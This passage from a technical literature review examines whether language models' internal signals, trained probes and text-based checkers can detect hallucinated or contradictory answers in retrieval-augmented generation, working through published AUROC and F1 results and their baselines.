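| Method | Qwen3 0.6B's answers: precision, recall, F1 | GPT-4.1 mini's answers: precision, recall, F1 |
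|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 0.64, 0.90, 0.75 | 0.63, 0.94, 0.75 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, asked directly | 0.70, 0.20, 0.32 | 0.79, 0.31, 0.45 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4.1 | 0.68, 0.90, 0.78 | 0.75, 0.77, 0.76 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 0.77, 0.93, 0.84 | 0.92, 0.66, 0.77 |

A detector that flags nearly every answer can have a high F1, so InterpDetect's 0.75 on answers from GPT-4.1 mini is meaningful only if it beats that baseline. The published percentages are consistent with 83 hallucinated answers among at least 166. On those numbers, flagging every answer would give an F1 of at most 0.67, so InterpDetect found a real signal. For Qwen's own answers, flagging everything could give an F1 of up to 0.80, so that result is inconclusive. Another weakness is that the labels came from LettuceDetect, a text-based detector, with language models as a check, so the classifier may have learned to reproduce LettuceDetect's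 mistakes.

When Qwen's internals are used to score GPT-4.1 mini's answers, they show how Qwen processes the document and the finished answer, not whether GPT-4.1 mini used the document. Tan and colleagues argue that any model's internals can be used, because a grounded answer should depend on the context whichever model reads it. A simpler explanation is that the context score detects whether the answer resembles the source. The chunk-level score comes close to doing this by design, since an embedding model compares the two texts. A useful control would match each answer sentence with the most similar passage by embedding alone, without attention.

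Scores that don't use an embedding model also work when a different model calculates them. Yeh and colleagues found that LUMINA worked at least as well on Llama 3 8B's answers when run with Llama 2 7B as when run with Llama 3 8B itself. Chuang and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B over text that the 7B model had written and trained classifiers on the larger model's lookback ratios. With marked spans, these classifiers scored 0.84 when transferred in either direction between questions and summaries, about the same as the 0.85 and 0.82 from the 7B model's own attention. So, as with the Grounding Probe, much of the signal probably comes from the relation between the answer and the documents rather than from the generator's use of them.

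## Do internal signals show that an answer contradicts its source?

A model's internal signals cannot show whether an answer contradicts a source that the model never read. If the source was in the prompt, some signals may carry that information, and each kind of signal needs to be tested separately.

### Evidence the model never read

If a model answers a question from parametric knowledge and someone later checks the answer against a document, a detector that uses only the question and the answer gives the same score whether the document supports or contradicts the answer. This is also true of probes, because the hidden states they read depend only on the question, the answer and the model's weights.

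A detector whose scores do not depend on the source document has an AUROC of 0.5 on matched pairs, where the same question and answer appear once with a supporting document and once with a contradicting one. Suppose three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 with either document. Of the nine comparisons between a contradicted and a supported case, three favour the contradicted case, three favour the supported one and three are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. This holds for any number of pairs, and more training data or a better layer would not change it. If the scores vary randomly, as they do when the detector samples answers, the expected AUROC is still 0.5.

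Real data are rarely matched like this. Accurate documents mostly deny false answers, so a detector of factual errors will also tend to flag contradictions. For yes-or-no questions, the link is easy to calculate. Let A be the detector's AUROC for factual errors and c the share of documents that are correct. If half the answers are false, and the documents' accuracy is unrelated to the answers and their scores, then

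AUROC for contradictions = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(2c − 1).

With A = 0.85, this gives 0.85 when every document is correct, 0.78 when 90% are, 0.5 when half are and 0.29 when only 20% are. The detector and its scores are the same in each case. A good result on accurate documents is therefore no evidence that the detector can check answers against documents it wasn't given.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes what internal signals can predict on average from what can be certified once someone supplies external evidence. For example, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy tends to be lower for wrong answers about citations than for correct ones, and concludes that checking citations requires an external lookup.

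### Four answers to one passage

The argument above does not apply when the source is in the prompt, because each answer token can attend to the source, and its hidden state may encode a comparison between the answer and the source. But a detector reduces the model's internals to one score, and that score may measure something other than this comparison.

The example passage is "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. Workers finished it in 1899. Ticket sales rose by 4% last year." As before, the date is wrong. The last three columns of the table are predictions based on how the scores work, not measurements.

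| Answer | Where it came from | Relation to the passage | Uncertainty | Context use | Use of parametric knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sales rose by 4%. | Copied from the passage | Supported | Low | High | Low |
| Ticket sales fell by 4%. | Misread from the passage | Contradiction | Low, unless the model hesitated at "fell" | High | Low |
| The tower stands in Paris. | Recalled from training | Supported | Low | Low | High |
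| Workers finished it in 1889. | Recalled from training | Contradiction | Low if the model learned the date well, higher if the two years compete | Low | High |

A detector that flags low context use would catch the 1889 answer, miss "fell" and wrongly flag Paris. A detector that uses parametric-knowledge scores would give the same three results. Both scores indicate whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's parametric knowledge, but the passage can support or contradict either kind of answer.

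A detector that only identifies whether an answer came from parametric knowledge can still beat chance on real data. Let x be the share of contradictions that come from parametric knowledge, and y the share of supported answers that come from it. If the detector identified the origin of every answer perfectly, its AUROC would be (1 + x − y)/2, which is 0.7 when x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, and 0.5 when x and y are equal. Its AUROC therefore depends on how often the model misreads its documents, which can differ between models and tasks.

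The 1889 answer could still score high on context use if the score relies only on attention. Like the ReDeEP study, *CoRect* (2026) reports that models can lose a passage's information after attending to it.

### Five axioms for uncertainty

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, state how an uncertainty score should change when a system adds documents to the prompt. They compare the model's answers with and without the documents.

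| Axiom | Answer after adding documents | What the documents do | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Support it | Fall |
| 2 | Unchanged | Contradict it | Rise |
| 3 | Changed | Contradict the old answer and support the new one | Fall |
| 4 | Changed | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise |
| 5 | Unchanged | Have nothing to do with it | Stay about the same |

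The axioms assume that the documents are true and consistent with each other, so an answer that contradicts them is also factually wrong. In the Eiffel Tower example, the passage is false, so a model that keeps its answer of 1889 has no factual reason to become less certain.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven scores on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The scores included predictive entropy (the average of −log P over sampled answers), semantic entropy, and three black-box measures of how similar the sampled answers are. None of the seven uses hidden states or attention weights, so the results are not evidence about probes.

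On PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities of varying popularity, Llama 2's average uncertainty fell in every test of axioms 2 and 4, where it should have risen. For example, semantic entropy fell from 4.16 to 3.55 when the model kept an answer that the documents contradicted. Not all of the falls were statistically significant. Even irrelevant documents lowered average uncertainty on PopQA. Results for axiom 5 were mixed. For Mistral, all seven methods met it on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

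A score that fails an axiom can still be useful as a detector, because a detector compares answers that were all written with documents. Adding documents from a standard keyword search lowered the average predictive entropy of unchanged answers from 0.74 to 0.42 when they were correct and from 1.07 to 0.75 when they were wrong, so the wrong answers remained more uncertain. With a different retriever, the AUROC for ranking Llama 2's answers across three datasets was 0.62 to 0.68 for predictive entropy and 0.64 to 0.73 for semantic entropy, which is modest but better than chance.

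The main test also defined contradiction loosely, counting an answer as contradicted if it didn't match the reference answer, even if the retrieved documents contained nothing about it. A second version used a natural language inference model to compare answers with the documents and gave similar results, but it grouped neutral cases with supported ones. Neither version properly separates contradictions from baseless additions.

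Soudani and colleagues then multiplied each uncertainty score by a correction factor:

factor = k₄ − [k₁ · (similarity of the two answers) + k₂ · (support for the old answer) + k₃ · (support for the new answer)].

One measure of support was MiniCheck, a model trained to check sentences against a document. Another, CTI, counts the tokens whose predicted probabilities change when the documents are added, so it measures context use. Across four uncertainty scores and three datasets, MiniCheck raised AUROC by 2.7 to 9.8 points, while CTI changed it by −1.2 to +3.8 points. MiniCheck's gain was larger in all 12 comparisons.

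This fits the prediction that context use doesn't show whether an answer agrees with its source. It also means most of the improvement came from a separate model reading the text. With MiniCheck, k₃ was 0.90 and k₁ and k₂ were 0.05 each, so the factor depended almost entirely on whether the documents supported the new answer.

### Why a grounded answer can look uncertain

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism that explains why entropy performs poorly. They focused on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If the passage contains "finished it in 1899" and the model has just written "finished it in", an induction head attends to "1899" and makes that token more likely.

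Copying should make the model more certain, and overall it does. When Kuleshova and colleagues replaced the output of the five strongest induction heads with an average value, entropy rose more than when they did the same to five random heads. But active induction heads also seem to activate "entropy neurons" in the last feedforward network. These neurons make the hidden state vector longer, with little effect on which token is ahead. The normalisation step that follows shrinks all the token scores together. If two tokens' scores shrink from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, the probability of the leading token falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

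Two further experiments support this account. Disabling the induction heads reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, and disabling the entropy neurons lowered entropy. Induction heads lower entropy overall, but they partly offset this by activating the entropy neurons, which raise it. A correct answer copied from the passage can therefore look more uncertain than it otherwise would.

INTRYGUE tries to correct for this by multiplying entropy by the "SinkRate", which measures how strongly the answer's tokens all attend to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Attention tends to collect on that token when an induction head is inactive, so a low SinkRate indicates active copying and reduces the entropy more. For example, an entropy of 0.6 becomes 0.54 with a SinkRate of 0.9, but 0.18 with a SinkRate of 0.3.

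On RAGTruth's question-answering task, one version of INTRYGUE scored 0.72 on Llama 2 7B and 0.73 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the highest entropy in the answer. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, the version that averages over tokens scored within 0.01 of plain average entropy on five of the six models.

The CoQA result is a problem for this explanation because Kuleshova and colleagues ran their ablation experiments on that dataset. If the side effect seriously distorted entropy there, correcting for it should have helped more. They suggest that CoQA's short answers often require reasoning instead of copying. The gains on RAGTruth may instead come from SinkRate as a separate signal, since SinkRate alone distinguished hallucinated from grounded answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73.

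INTRYGUE measures copying from the context, and Kuleshova and colleagues warn that a model will get a low score if it faithfully copies a false document. A misreading could also get a low score. In "Ticket sales fell by 4%", the model copied every word except one, so its induction heads were probably active for most of the sentence.

### When perplexity works

The best evidence for uncertainty as a signal comes from Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* They had models answer questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD using retrieved passages, then asked the models to rewrite the answers with one unsupported change. The change could be a different name, date or number, a false link between two retrieved facts, or a plausible detail missing from the passages. They matched faithful and altered answers by word count, so length alone could barely distinguish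 them (AUROC 0.50 to 0.53).

Perplexity scored 0.81 to 0.91 across all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The best of three text-based methods, which included LettuceDetect, scored 0.68 to 0.84 and was below perplexity in every combination. This shows that token probabilities can reflect a mismatch between an answer and its source, and that uncertainty sometimes reflects contradiction. However, the altered answers mix contradictions with unsupported additions, and the two are not scored separately.

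The errors in the altered answers are also deliberate. A model asked to change "rose" to "fell" writes a word that it would probably not have chosen in an ordinary answer, which raises perplexity. If the model had misread the passage, "fell" might have been its most probable word. On 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth's question-answering task, average perplexity AUROC was only 0.58, and mean token probability did slightly better, at 0.63. Part of the drop may be because the tested models were reading answers that other models had written.

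Ansari and Agrahari also gave the models only the top retrieved passage and scored the errors that occurred naturally. In the two worst cases, wrong answers tended to have lower perplexity than correct ones.

| Model and dataset | One passage: unsupported answers | One passage: AUROC | Two passages: unsupported answers | Two passages: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 71 of 100 | 0.285 | 30 of 100 | 0.754 |
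| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 93 of 100 | 0.200 | 43 of 100 | 0.757 |

When the passage lacked the key fact, the models often supplied a plausible answer from knowledge stored in their weights and gave it a high probability. In some cases, they declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage didn't support. The Qwen result is imprecise because only seven answers were supported, but its 95% interval, from 0.07 to 0.40, is entirely below chance.

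Ansari and Agrahari conclude that perplexity measures the risk of hallucination only when the retrieved text constrains the answer. This is a reasonable reading of their results, but it is hard to apply. An operator would have to judge whether the passages contain the answer before trusting the score, and that judgment is a large part of checking the answer.

Even with good passages, a model may repeat an error it learned in training. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues from examples that such errors usually have low uncertainty.

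High uncertainty can be misleading too, because a reply that correctly says "The passage doesn't give the date" doesn't contradict the passage, whatever its entropy. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to replies that expressed uncertainty, above both types of hallucination that the paper studies. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, by contrast, reports that models trained to decline unanswerable questions do so with low entropy. Differences in training may explain why the results differ.

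### Conflict with the model's knowledge, and conflict with the answer

Several studies report that probes detect "knowledge conflict", meaning a conflict between the source and the model's parametric knowledge, with around 90% accuracy. A hallucination detector needs to find conflicts between the source and the answer, which can occur with or without a knowledge conflict. The table shows four cases for a model that has learned the correct date, 1889.

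| Year in the passage | Year in the answer | Does the source conflict with the model's knowledge? | Does the source conflict with the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 1899 | Yes | No |
| 1899 | 1889 | Yes | Yes |
| 1889 | 1889 | No | No |
| 1889 | 1898 | No | Yes |

Zhao, Du and colleagues (*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, 2024) gave Llama 3 8B questions with a passage that either agreed or disagreed with the answer the model had given without a passage. They trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. A follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), found the same rise towards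 the middle layers in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

These probes may have learned to recognise text that doesn't fit together, rather than conflict with the model's knowledge. Datasets of this kind often create conflicting passages by replacing a name in a real passage, and the new name may not fit the rest of the text. A useful control would run the probe on similarly altered passages about subjects the model knows nothing about. A probe that detects only conflict with the model's knowledge should find none.

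A probe that makes its prediction before the model has written anything cannot identify a contradictory answer. Its score depends only on the question and the source, so it is the same whether the model then writes 1899 or 1889. On pairs of supported and contradictory answers to the same prompt, its AUROC must therefore be 0.5.

Models differ in how often they contradict a passage that conflicts with what they have learned. In the follow-up's steering experiments, three models run without steering gave their learned answer to only 17% to 27% of questions where the passage conflicted with it. Some of the other answers may also have contradicted the passage by misreading it. But if most of them followed the passage, a detector that flagged every conflicting prompt would usually raise a false alarm.

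Zhao, Du and colleagues trained a second probe, on conflicting prompts only, to predict whether the model would follow the passage or its own knowledge, which is closer to what a detector has to predict. Its accuracy rose until layer 16, slightly later than the conflict probe's, which suggests that the model detects a conflict before resolving it. Together, the two probes might predict answers like 1889 in the table's second row, but they would still miss the misreading in the fourth row, where the source and the model's knowledge agree.

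### Later conflict probes

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes ProbeRAG, a system designed to make models follow their sources more closely. It splits the retrieved text into single statements and runs each through the model without the question or the answer. A conflict probe then classifies each statement's hidden state, and the model attends more to the statements marked as conflicting when it generates its answer.

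The training data come from MQuAKE, a dataset for editing facts in models, which pairs original facts with altered ones. Across three models, accuracy was 97% to 98% on MQuAKE's test set and 80% to 89% on three other datasets, so the probe transfers fairly well. But most of the altered facts are false, so the probe could be detecting false statements, much as SAPLMA does, rather than conflicts with what a particular model has learned. Testing it on facts the model gets wrong would distinguish the two explanations.

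In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a conflict in the input from one that affects a particular step of the model's reasoning. They studied three models that reason about images and text, using prompts that each contained one conflict between the image, the text and the model's parametric knowledge. The conflict appeared in the reasoning in 78% to 90% of cases, so a conflict in the prompt doesn't guarantee one in the output.

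Tang and colleagues' probes read each token as the model generates it, unlike the probes at the end of the prompt. They report AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99, but in their breakdown by error type, the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Such high AUROCs normally go with far fewer misses at that false-positive rate, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. If 5% of tokens involved a conflict, roughly the rate in these models, only about one in five flagged tokens would actually involve one.

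The labels also mark where incompatible information influenced the reasoning, not whether the final answer contradicts the source. A model might reason about both years before choosing the one in the passage. The tokens in that reasoning would count as conflict tokens, even though the answer would match the passage.

### A conflict doesn't show which side is right

Another way to detect conflict is to compare the model's predictions with and without the source. AdaCAD, a method for generating answers, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions and gives the source more influence when the divergence is large. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that this can't settle a conflict. They write the odds that the source, and not the model, is right as

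log odds = log(ρ_source / ρ_model) + log[P(signal | source right) / P(signal | model right)],

where ρ_source and ρ_model are the shares of conflicts in which each is right. If a signal is equally likely in both cases, the second term is 0 and the signal provides no help.

Swapping the two predictions doesn't change the divergence. This symmetry doesn't prove the point without data, because models may be more confident when they are right, which would make the divergence larger in those cases.

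Pham Van and Tran collected such data with GRACE, a benchmark that keeps a question fixed and changes only its context. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average divergence was 0.069 higher with wrong contexts than with right ones. Among the wrong contexts, however, the average was 0.375 for questions the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error. The divergence therefore increased with conflict but didn't show whether the model's own answer was right.

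AdaCAD uses the divergence to give the context more influence, which made answers worse when the context was wrong. On 267 questions that Llama could answer without help, a wrong context led the ordinary model to a wrong answer 20% of the time, compared with 70% with AdaCAD. When the context was right, AdaCAD had the best score of any method, because relying more on the context was then correct.

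GRACE measures whether answers are true, but a similar limit applies to measuring faithfulness to a source. As with LUMINA's context score, the model's prediction may change and still disagree with the source. For example, if a passage contradicting the date 1889 lowers that date's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will probably still write 1889.

Recent commercial models can also point out a conflict and still follow the document. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4, multiple-choice questions that the models had already shown they could answer correctly, along with documents that supported a wrong option. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. Those responses were much more likely to keep the correct answer, but some, especially from Gemini and Qwen, still adopted the document's answer.

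An accurate faithfulness detector would flag the responses that kept the correct answer, since they contradict the document, and pass those that adopted the document's error. Whether that is desirable depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer only from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89% when the passage agreed with that knowledge but 34% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. When the two conflicted, the model should have contradicted the passage, and a faithfulness detector might well have passed most of its wrong answers.

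## Can trained probes or text-based checkers close the gap?

Most of the signals in the previous section do not measure whether the answer agrees with its source. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to have a separate model compare the two texts. The other is to train a probe on labels that record whether the source supports the answer, in the hope that hidden states already contain this information.

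### Checking the text directly

A direct check splits the answer into claims, finds the relevant passage for each, and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not address it. In the Eiffel Tower example, it should mark Paris as supported, Eiffel's company as not addressed, and 1889 as contradicted.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes small models that estimate whether a document supports a single claim. The models learned from realistic errors written by GPT-4, and a version with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets at 1/400 of the cost. A low score can mean that the document contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it.

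MiniCheck's results vary widely between datasets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.987 on two versions of a question-answering dataset when MiniCheck had reliable evidence. In tests by Ridder and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.81 on HaluEval's questions but 0.63 on RAGTruth's question-answering task. RAGTruth's answers average 140 to 200 tokens and may contain one wrong phrase among many sound ones, which a checker that scores the whole answer can easily miss.

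*LettuceDetect* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring every token. Its developers trained ModernBERT, a text encoder, on the spans that RAGTruth's annotators had marked. The encoder reads the source, question and answer together, and the detector groups neighbouring answer tokens into a span if their hallucination probability is above 0.5. The output shows which words are doubtful, but not which passage they conflict with. The detector also performs best on the dataset it was trained on. Ridder and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.92 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, 0.77 on HaluEval's questions and 0.61 on HDM-Bench, another dataset of natural hallucinations.

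### Tracing each claim to its evidence

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks every claim in an answer against the full source. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims and compares each claim first with overlapping chunks of 25 source sentences, then with the whole source, because the evidence may be spread out. In one example, a claim about extending a free trial combines three sentences of a policy. No small chunk contains all three, so the claim looks unsupported until the model reads the full text. RT4CHART flags the answer if the source contradicts or doesn't address even one claim, and it also returns the source sentences behind its verdict.

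Yu and colleagues tested it on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, because the original annotators had missed many errors. For RAGTruth++, new annotators reviewed 408 of the answers and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. For RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues themselves reviewed 1,546 of the 2,675 test answers.

| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision, recall, F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision, recall, F1 |
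|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.845, 0.718, 0.776 | 0.781, 0.920, 0.845 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 0.808, 0.983, 0.887 | 0.663, 0.992, 0.795 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921, 0.233, 0.371 | 0.907, 0.545, 0.681 |
| Vectara's commercial checker | 1.000, 0.269, 0.424 | 0.894, 0.608, 0.724 |

LettuceDetect's recall is low partly because it was trained on labels that missed many of the errors now being counted. RAGTruth-Enhance labels roughly 59% of answers as hallucinated, about 1.68 times as many as the original labels did, so flagging every answer would give a baseline F1 of about 0.74. RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini clearly exceeds that baseline.

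GLM-4.7, which Yu and colleagues chose as a stronger judge, is harder to assess. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 88% of the RAGTruth-Enhance answers. On RAGTruth++, its figures suggest that up to 82% of the answers could be hallucinated. If 82% were, flagging every answer would score 0.90.

The relabelling may also favour language-model judges. Yu and colleagues reviewed only the answers where a language model disagreed with the original label, plus a spot check of 70 where it agreed. They kept the original label for the rest, so errors that both the model and the first annotators missed are still unmarked.

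### Where the direct check fails

RT4CHART is much weaker at identifying contradictions than at flagging hallucinated answers in general. On RAGTruth-Enhance, its F1 for answers with a contradiction was 0.496, with a recall of 0.409. It may have labeled some of the contradictions it missed as baseless additions, which would still flag the answer but for the wrong reason. When it did detect a contradiction, the source text it cited overlapped with the annotators' evidence with an F1 of 0.548. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini do the whole task in one prompt, its F1 was lower for both contradictions (0.332) and evidence overlap (0.357).

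The text-based checker RT4CHART can miss a change in certainty, such as when an answer turns "may have" into "did". It can also flag a sound answer when the retrieved passages repeat or contradict each other.

Retrieval can also cause mistakes before the check begins. If the retriever returns a passage about ticket sales that omits the tower's history, the true date, 1889, will count as a baseless addition. If the passage wrongly gives 1899, an answer of 1899 will pass. Yu and colleagues accept both outcomes because they measure faithfulness to the retrieved text. An operator who cares about truth needs better documents, which a text-based checker or an observer can read even if the generator never saw them.

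### A probe on logical contradictions

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of whether hidden states can encode the comparison. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, they had Gemma 2 models read a text followed by a final sentence, then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last full stop. The Gemma models were observers, since other models had written the final sentences.

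On two sets of news articles, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. The hallucinated sentences were meant to add a detail that the reader could not infer from the article, so this mainly tested baseless additions. The ContraTales dataset tests contradictions, such as a story that establishes that a character is bald and ends with the character going for a haircut. The 9-billion-parameter observer scored 0.75 on this dataset, and its best layers scored 0.70 in another experiment. If half the endings are contradictory, flagging all of them would give an F1 score of 0.67.

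The 27-billion-parameter observer scored higher, at 0.84. Fine-tuning the smaller observer on 1,000 correct story endings raised its score to 0.89, but O'Neill and colleagues do not make clear whether any of those endings also appear in the test data. If some do, the probe could have learned to recognise familiar text.

The news probe may also respond to repetition. On ordinary text, it gave its lowest scores to passages with repeated phrases. When O'Neill and colleagues pushed Gemma 2 2B's hidden states in the direction of hallucination, 86% of its summaries contained hallucinations and fewer than 5% were repetitive. Pushing the hidden states the other way made 84% of the summaries repetitive. If the probe partly measures how far a sentence departs from earlier text, it should be better at finding invented details than contradictions written in words from that text.

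Still, ContraTales provides some evidence that a probe can detect contradictions. The larger observer scored well above both the attention ratios from Lookback Lens (0.48) and a measure of word overlap (0.66) on the same stories. However, all the errors were deliberate, and a model's natural misreadings may be harder to detect.

### Distances between the source and the answer

Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, measure departure from the source explicitly. They collect one vector per token from a few attention heads and compare the prompt's vectors x with the answer's vectors y:

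MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y).

The function k is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for dissimilar ones, so the distance is large when the answer's vectors resemble each other more than they resemble the prompt's. The method converts this distance into a score between 0 and 1 so that long and short texts can be compared.

AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on SQuAD, but only from 0.64 to 0.69 on RAGTruth's question-answering task and from 0.53 to 0.60 on its summaries. The highest token entropy, a grey-box score, did about as well on both RAGTruth tasks.

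Oblovatny and colleagues found that their score correlates with the output of an entailment model. They also chose attention heads using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, and got similar results on RAGTruth without any hallucination labels. But when they chose the heads using MNLI, another entailment dataset, AUROC on SQuAD fell to between 0.40 and 0.43.

They describe a contradiction as new information that is either absent from the source or opposed to it, which combines two errors that a contradiction detector needs to separate. The formula has the same weakness. If the source contains "Ticket sales rose by 4%", the claim "Ticket sales fell by 4%" changes only one word. The hidden states may differ, but averaging over all the tokens can easily hide the difference.

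### Learning from grounding labels

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, used an external judge only to label the training data. Llama 2 7B answered questions about SQuAD passages, and Mistral 7B labeled whether the passage supported each answer. Probes then learned to predict those labels from Llama's hidden states.

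The best probe, a small transformer that reads the states of every layer and token, reached an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 new answers. A simpler classifier that reads the average of those states scored 0.744, which means averaging loses much of the signal. Llama had the passage in its prompt, so these results are consistent with the earlier argument about evidence the model never read.

The result is little evidence that the probe can detect contradictions, though. The dataset includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage, and any specific answer to one of them counts as a hallucination. A probe could do well by recognising that the model has answered such a question, without comparing the answer with any particular sentence in the passage. The labels also come from a 7-billion-parameter judge, so the probe may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

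RAGognizer goes further and changes the hidden states themselves. Ridder and colleagues attach a small neural network, the detection head, to a middle layer and train it together with the generator to minimise

loss = text prediction loss + λ · hallucination detection loss,

with λ = 1. The training labels mark individual hallucinated tokens in answers to questions about recent Wikipedia facts. The models could not have learned these facts in training, so a correct answer had to come from the passage. For half the prompts, Ridder and colleagues left out the passage with the answer.

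This training also changed what the models wrote. Llama 2 7B's hallucination rate fell from 57% to 13%, partly because it learned to decline questions that its documents couldn't answer. As a detector, a version of RAGognizer based on Qwen3 4B had an average AUROC of 0.864 across four question-answering datasets, compared with 0.749 for MiniCheck and 0.739 for LettuceDetect. Its AUROC was 0.949 on the one dataset it had trained on and ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 on the other three.

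### Probe, checker and judge on the same answers

Rathmayr and colleagues compared the Grounding Probe with several text-based methods on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers.

| Method | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Four observers, asked directly | 0.418 to 0.728 | – |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Grounding Probe, 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.894 | 0.763 |
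| Grounding Probe and LettuceDetect, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The comparison with LettuceDetect is the most useful because both methods were trained on RAGTruth's labels, a control that OpenHalDet lacked. The probe leads LettuceDetect by 0.030, much less than it leads MiniCheck. Some of that lead may come from size, since the observer has about 35 times as many parameters as LettuceDetect. With a 3-billion-parameter observer, the lead shrinks to 0.015. Most of the lead comes from summaries, where the probe scores 0.838 and LettuceDetect 0.746. LettuceDetect is slightly better on data-to-text.

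Averaging the probe's scores with LettuceDetect's helped on answers from all six generators. On GPT-4's answers, AUROC rose to 0.872, from 0.811 for the probe alone and 0.767 for LettuceDetect alone, so the two methods make partly different mistakes. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights (0.45 for LettuceDetect and 0.55 for the probe) on the test set, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC.

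MiniCheck and the prompted observers had a harder task because they had not learned the annotators' habits. Any real error they flagged that the annotators had missed counted as a false alarm. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.418 also suggests that the single prompt worked poorly for some observers.

These observers are also far from the strongest available judges. GPT-5 had the highest F1 scores in Tan and colleagues' test on financial reports. GLM-4.7's results come from different labels and a longer procedure, so they can't be compared with the probe's. The observers' low scores are therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain information a good judge could not get from the text.

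### Contradictions counted separately

None of the AUROCs in the last table shows how well a method detects contradictions. Rathmayr and colleagues gave an answer the same label whether its marked span was a conflict or a baseless addition. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does the same and acknowledges that this discards the type of error. If c is the share of hallucinated answers that contain a contradiction, the total is

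AUROC = c · AUROC(contradictions) + (1 − c) · AUROC(other hallucinations).

With c = 0.2, a probe that ranked contradictions at chance could reach 0.894 overall if it scored 0.99 on the other hallucinations. This case is extreme, but it is consistent with the published total.

The few results that separate the two errors suggest this is a real problem for text-based methods. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) trained an encoder to recover each hidden word of an answer from the source. If no source token matches well, the word counts as hallucinated. In a manual check, the encoder misjudged 12 of 71 words from baseless additions but 32 of 41 words from conflicts. It both flagged the word and identified relevant evidence for only 5 of those 41. The encoder may have missed so many conflicts because a wrong number can closely resemble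 the right one.

*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) breaks answers into links between concepts and reports an AUROC for each RAGTruth label. An entailment check against the source scored 0.806 on subtle baseless additions but 0.666 on evident conflicts, which Niu and colleagues had defined as easy to verify. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other sampled answers instead of the source, did better on those conflicts, at 0.735. The likely reason is that a model often doesn't repeat a misreading when it answers again, so the samples disagree, whereas it may invent the same extra detail each time.

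There is less evidence for detectors that read internals. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) trained a classifier on three features of a second model's attention, such as how much attention each answer token receives from later ones. The classifier detected conflicts more often than baseless additions in data-to-text, but the reverse was true in question answering and summaries. Attention features can therefore help find contradictions in at least one task. But the classifier's overall token-level F1 was only 0.43 to 0.56 with all three features, about the same as that of a language model fine-tuned to mark hallucinated spans.

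A probe's score also doesn't identify which passage in the source conflicts with the flagged answer. A reviewer still has to search for it, unless the system adds a method that returns evidence, such as RT4CHART.

### Changing the source and keeping the answer

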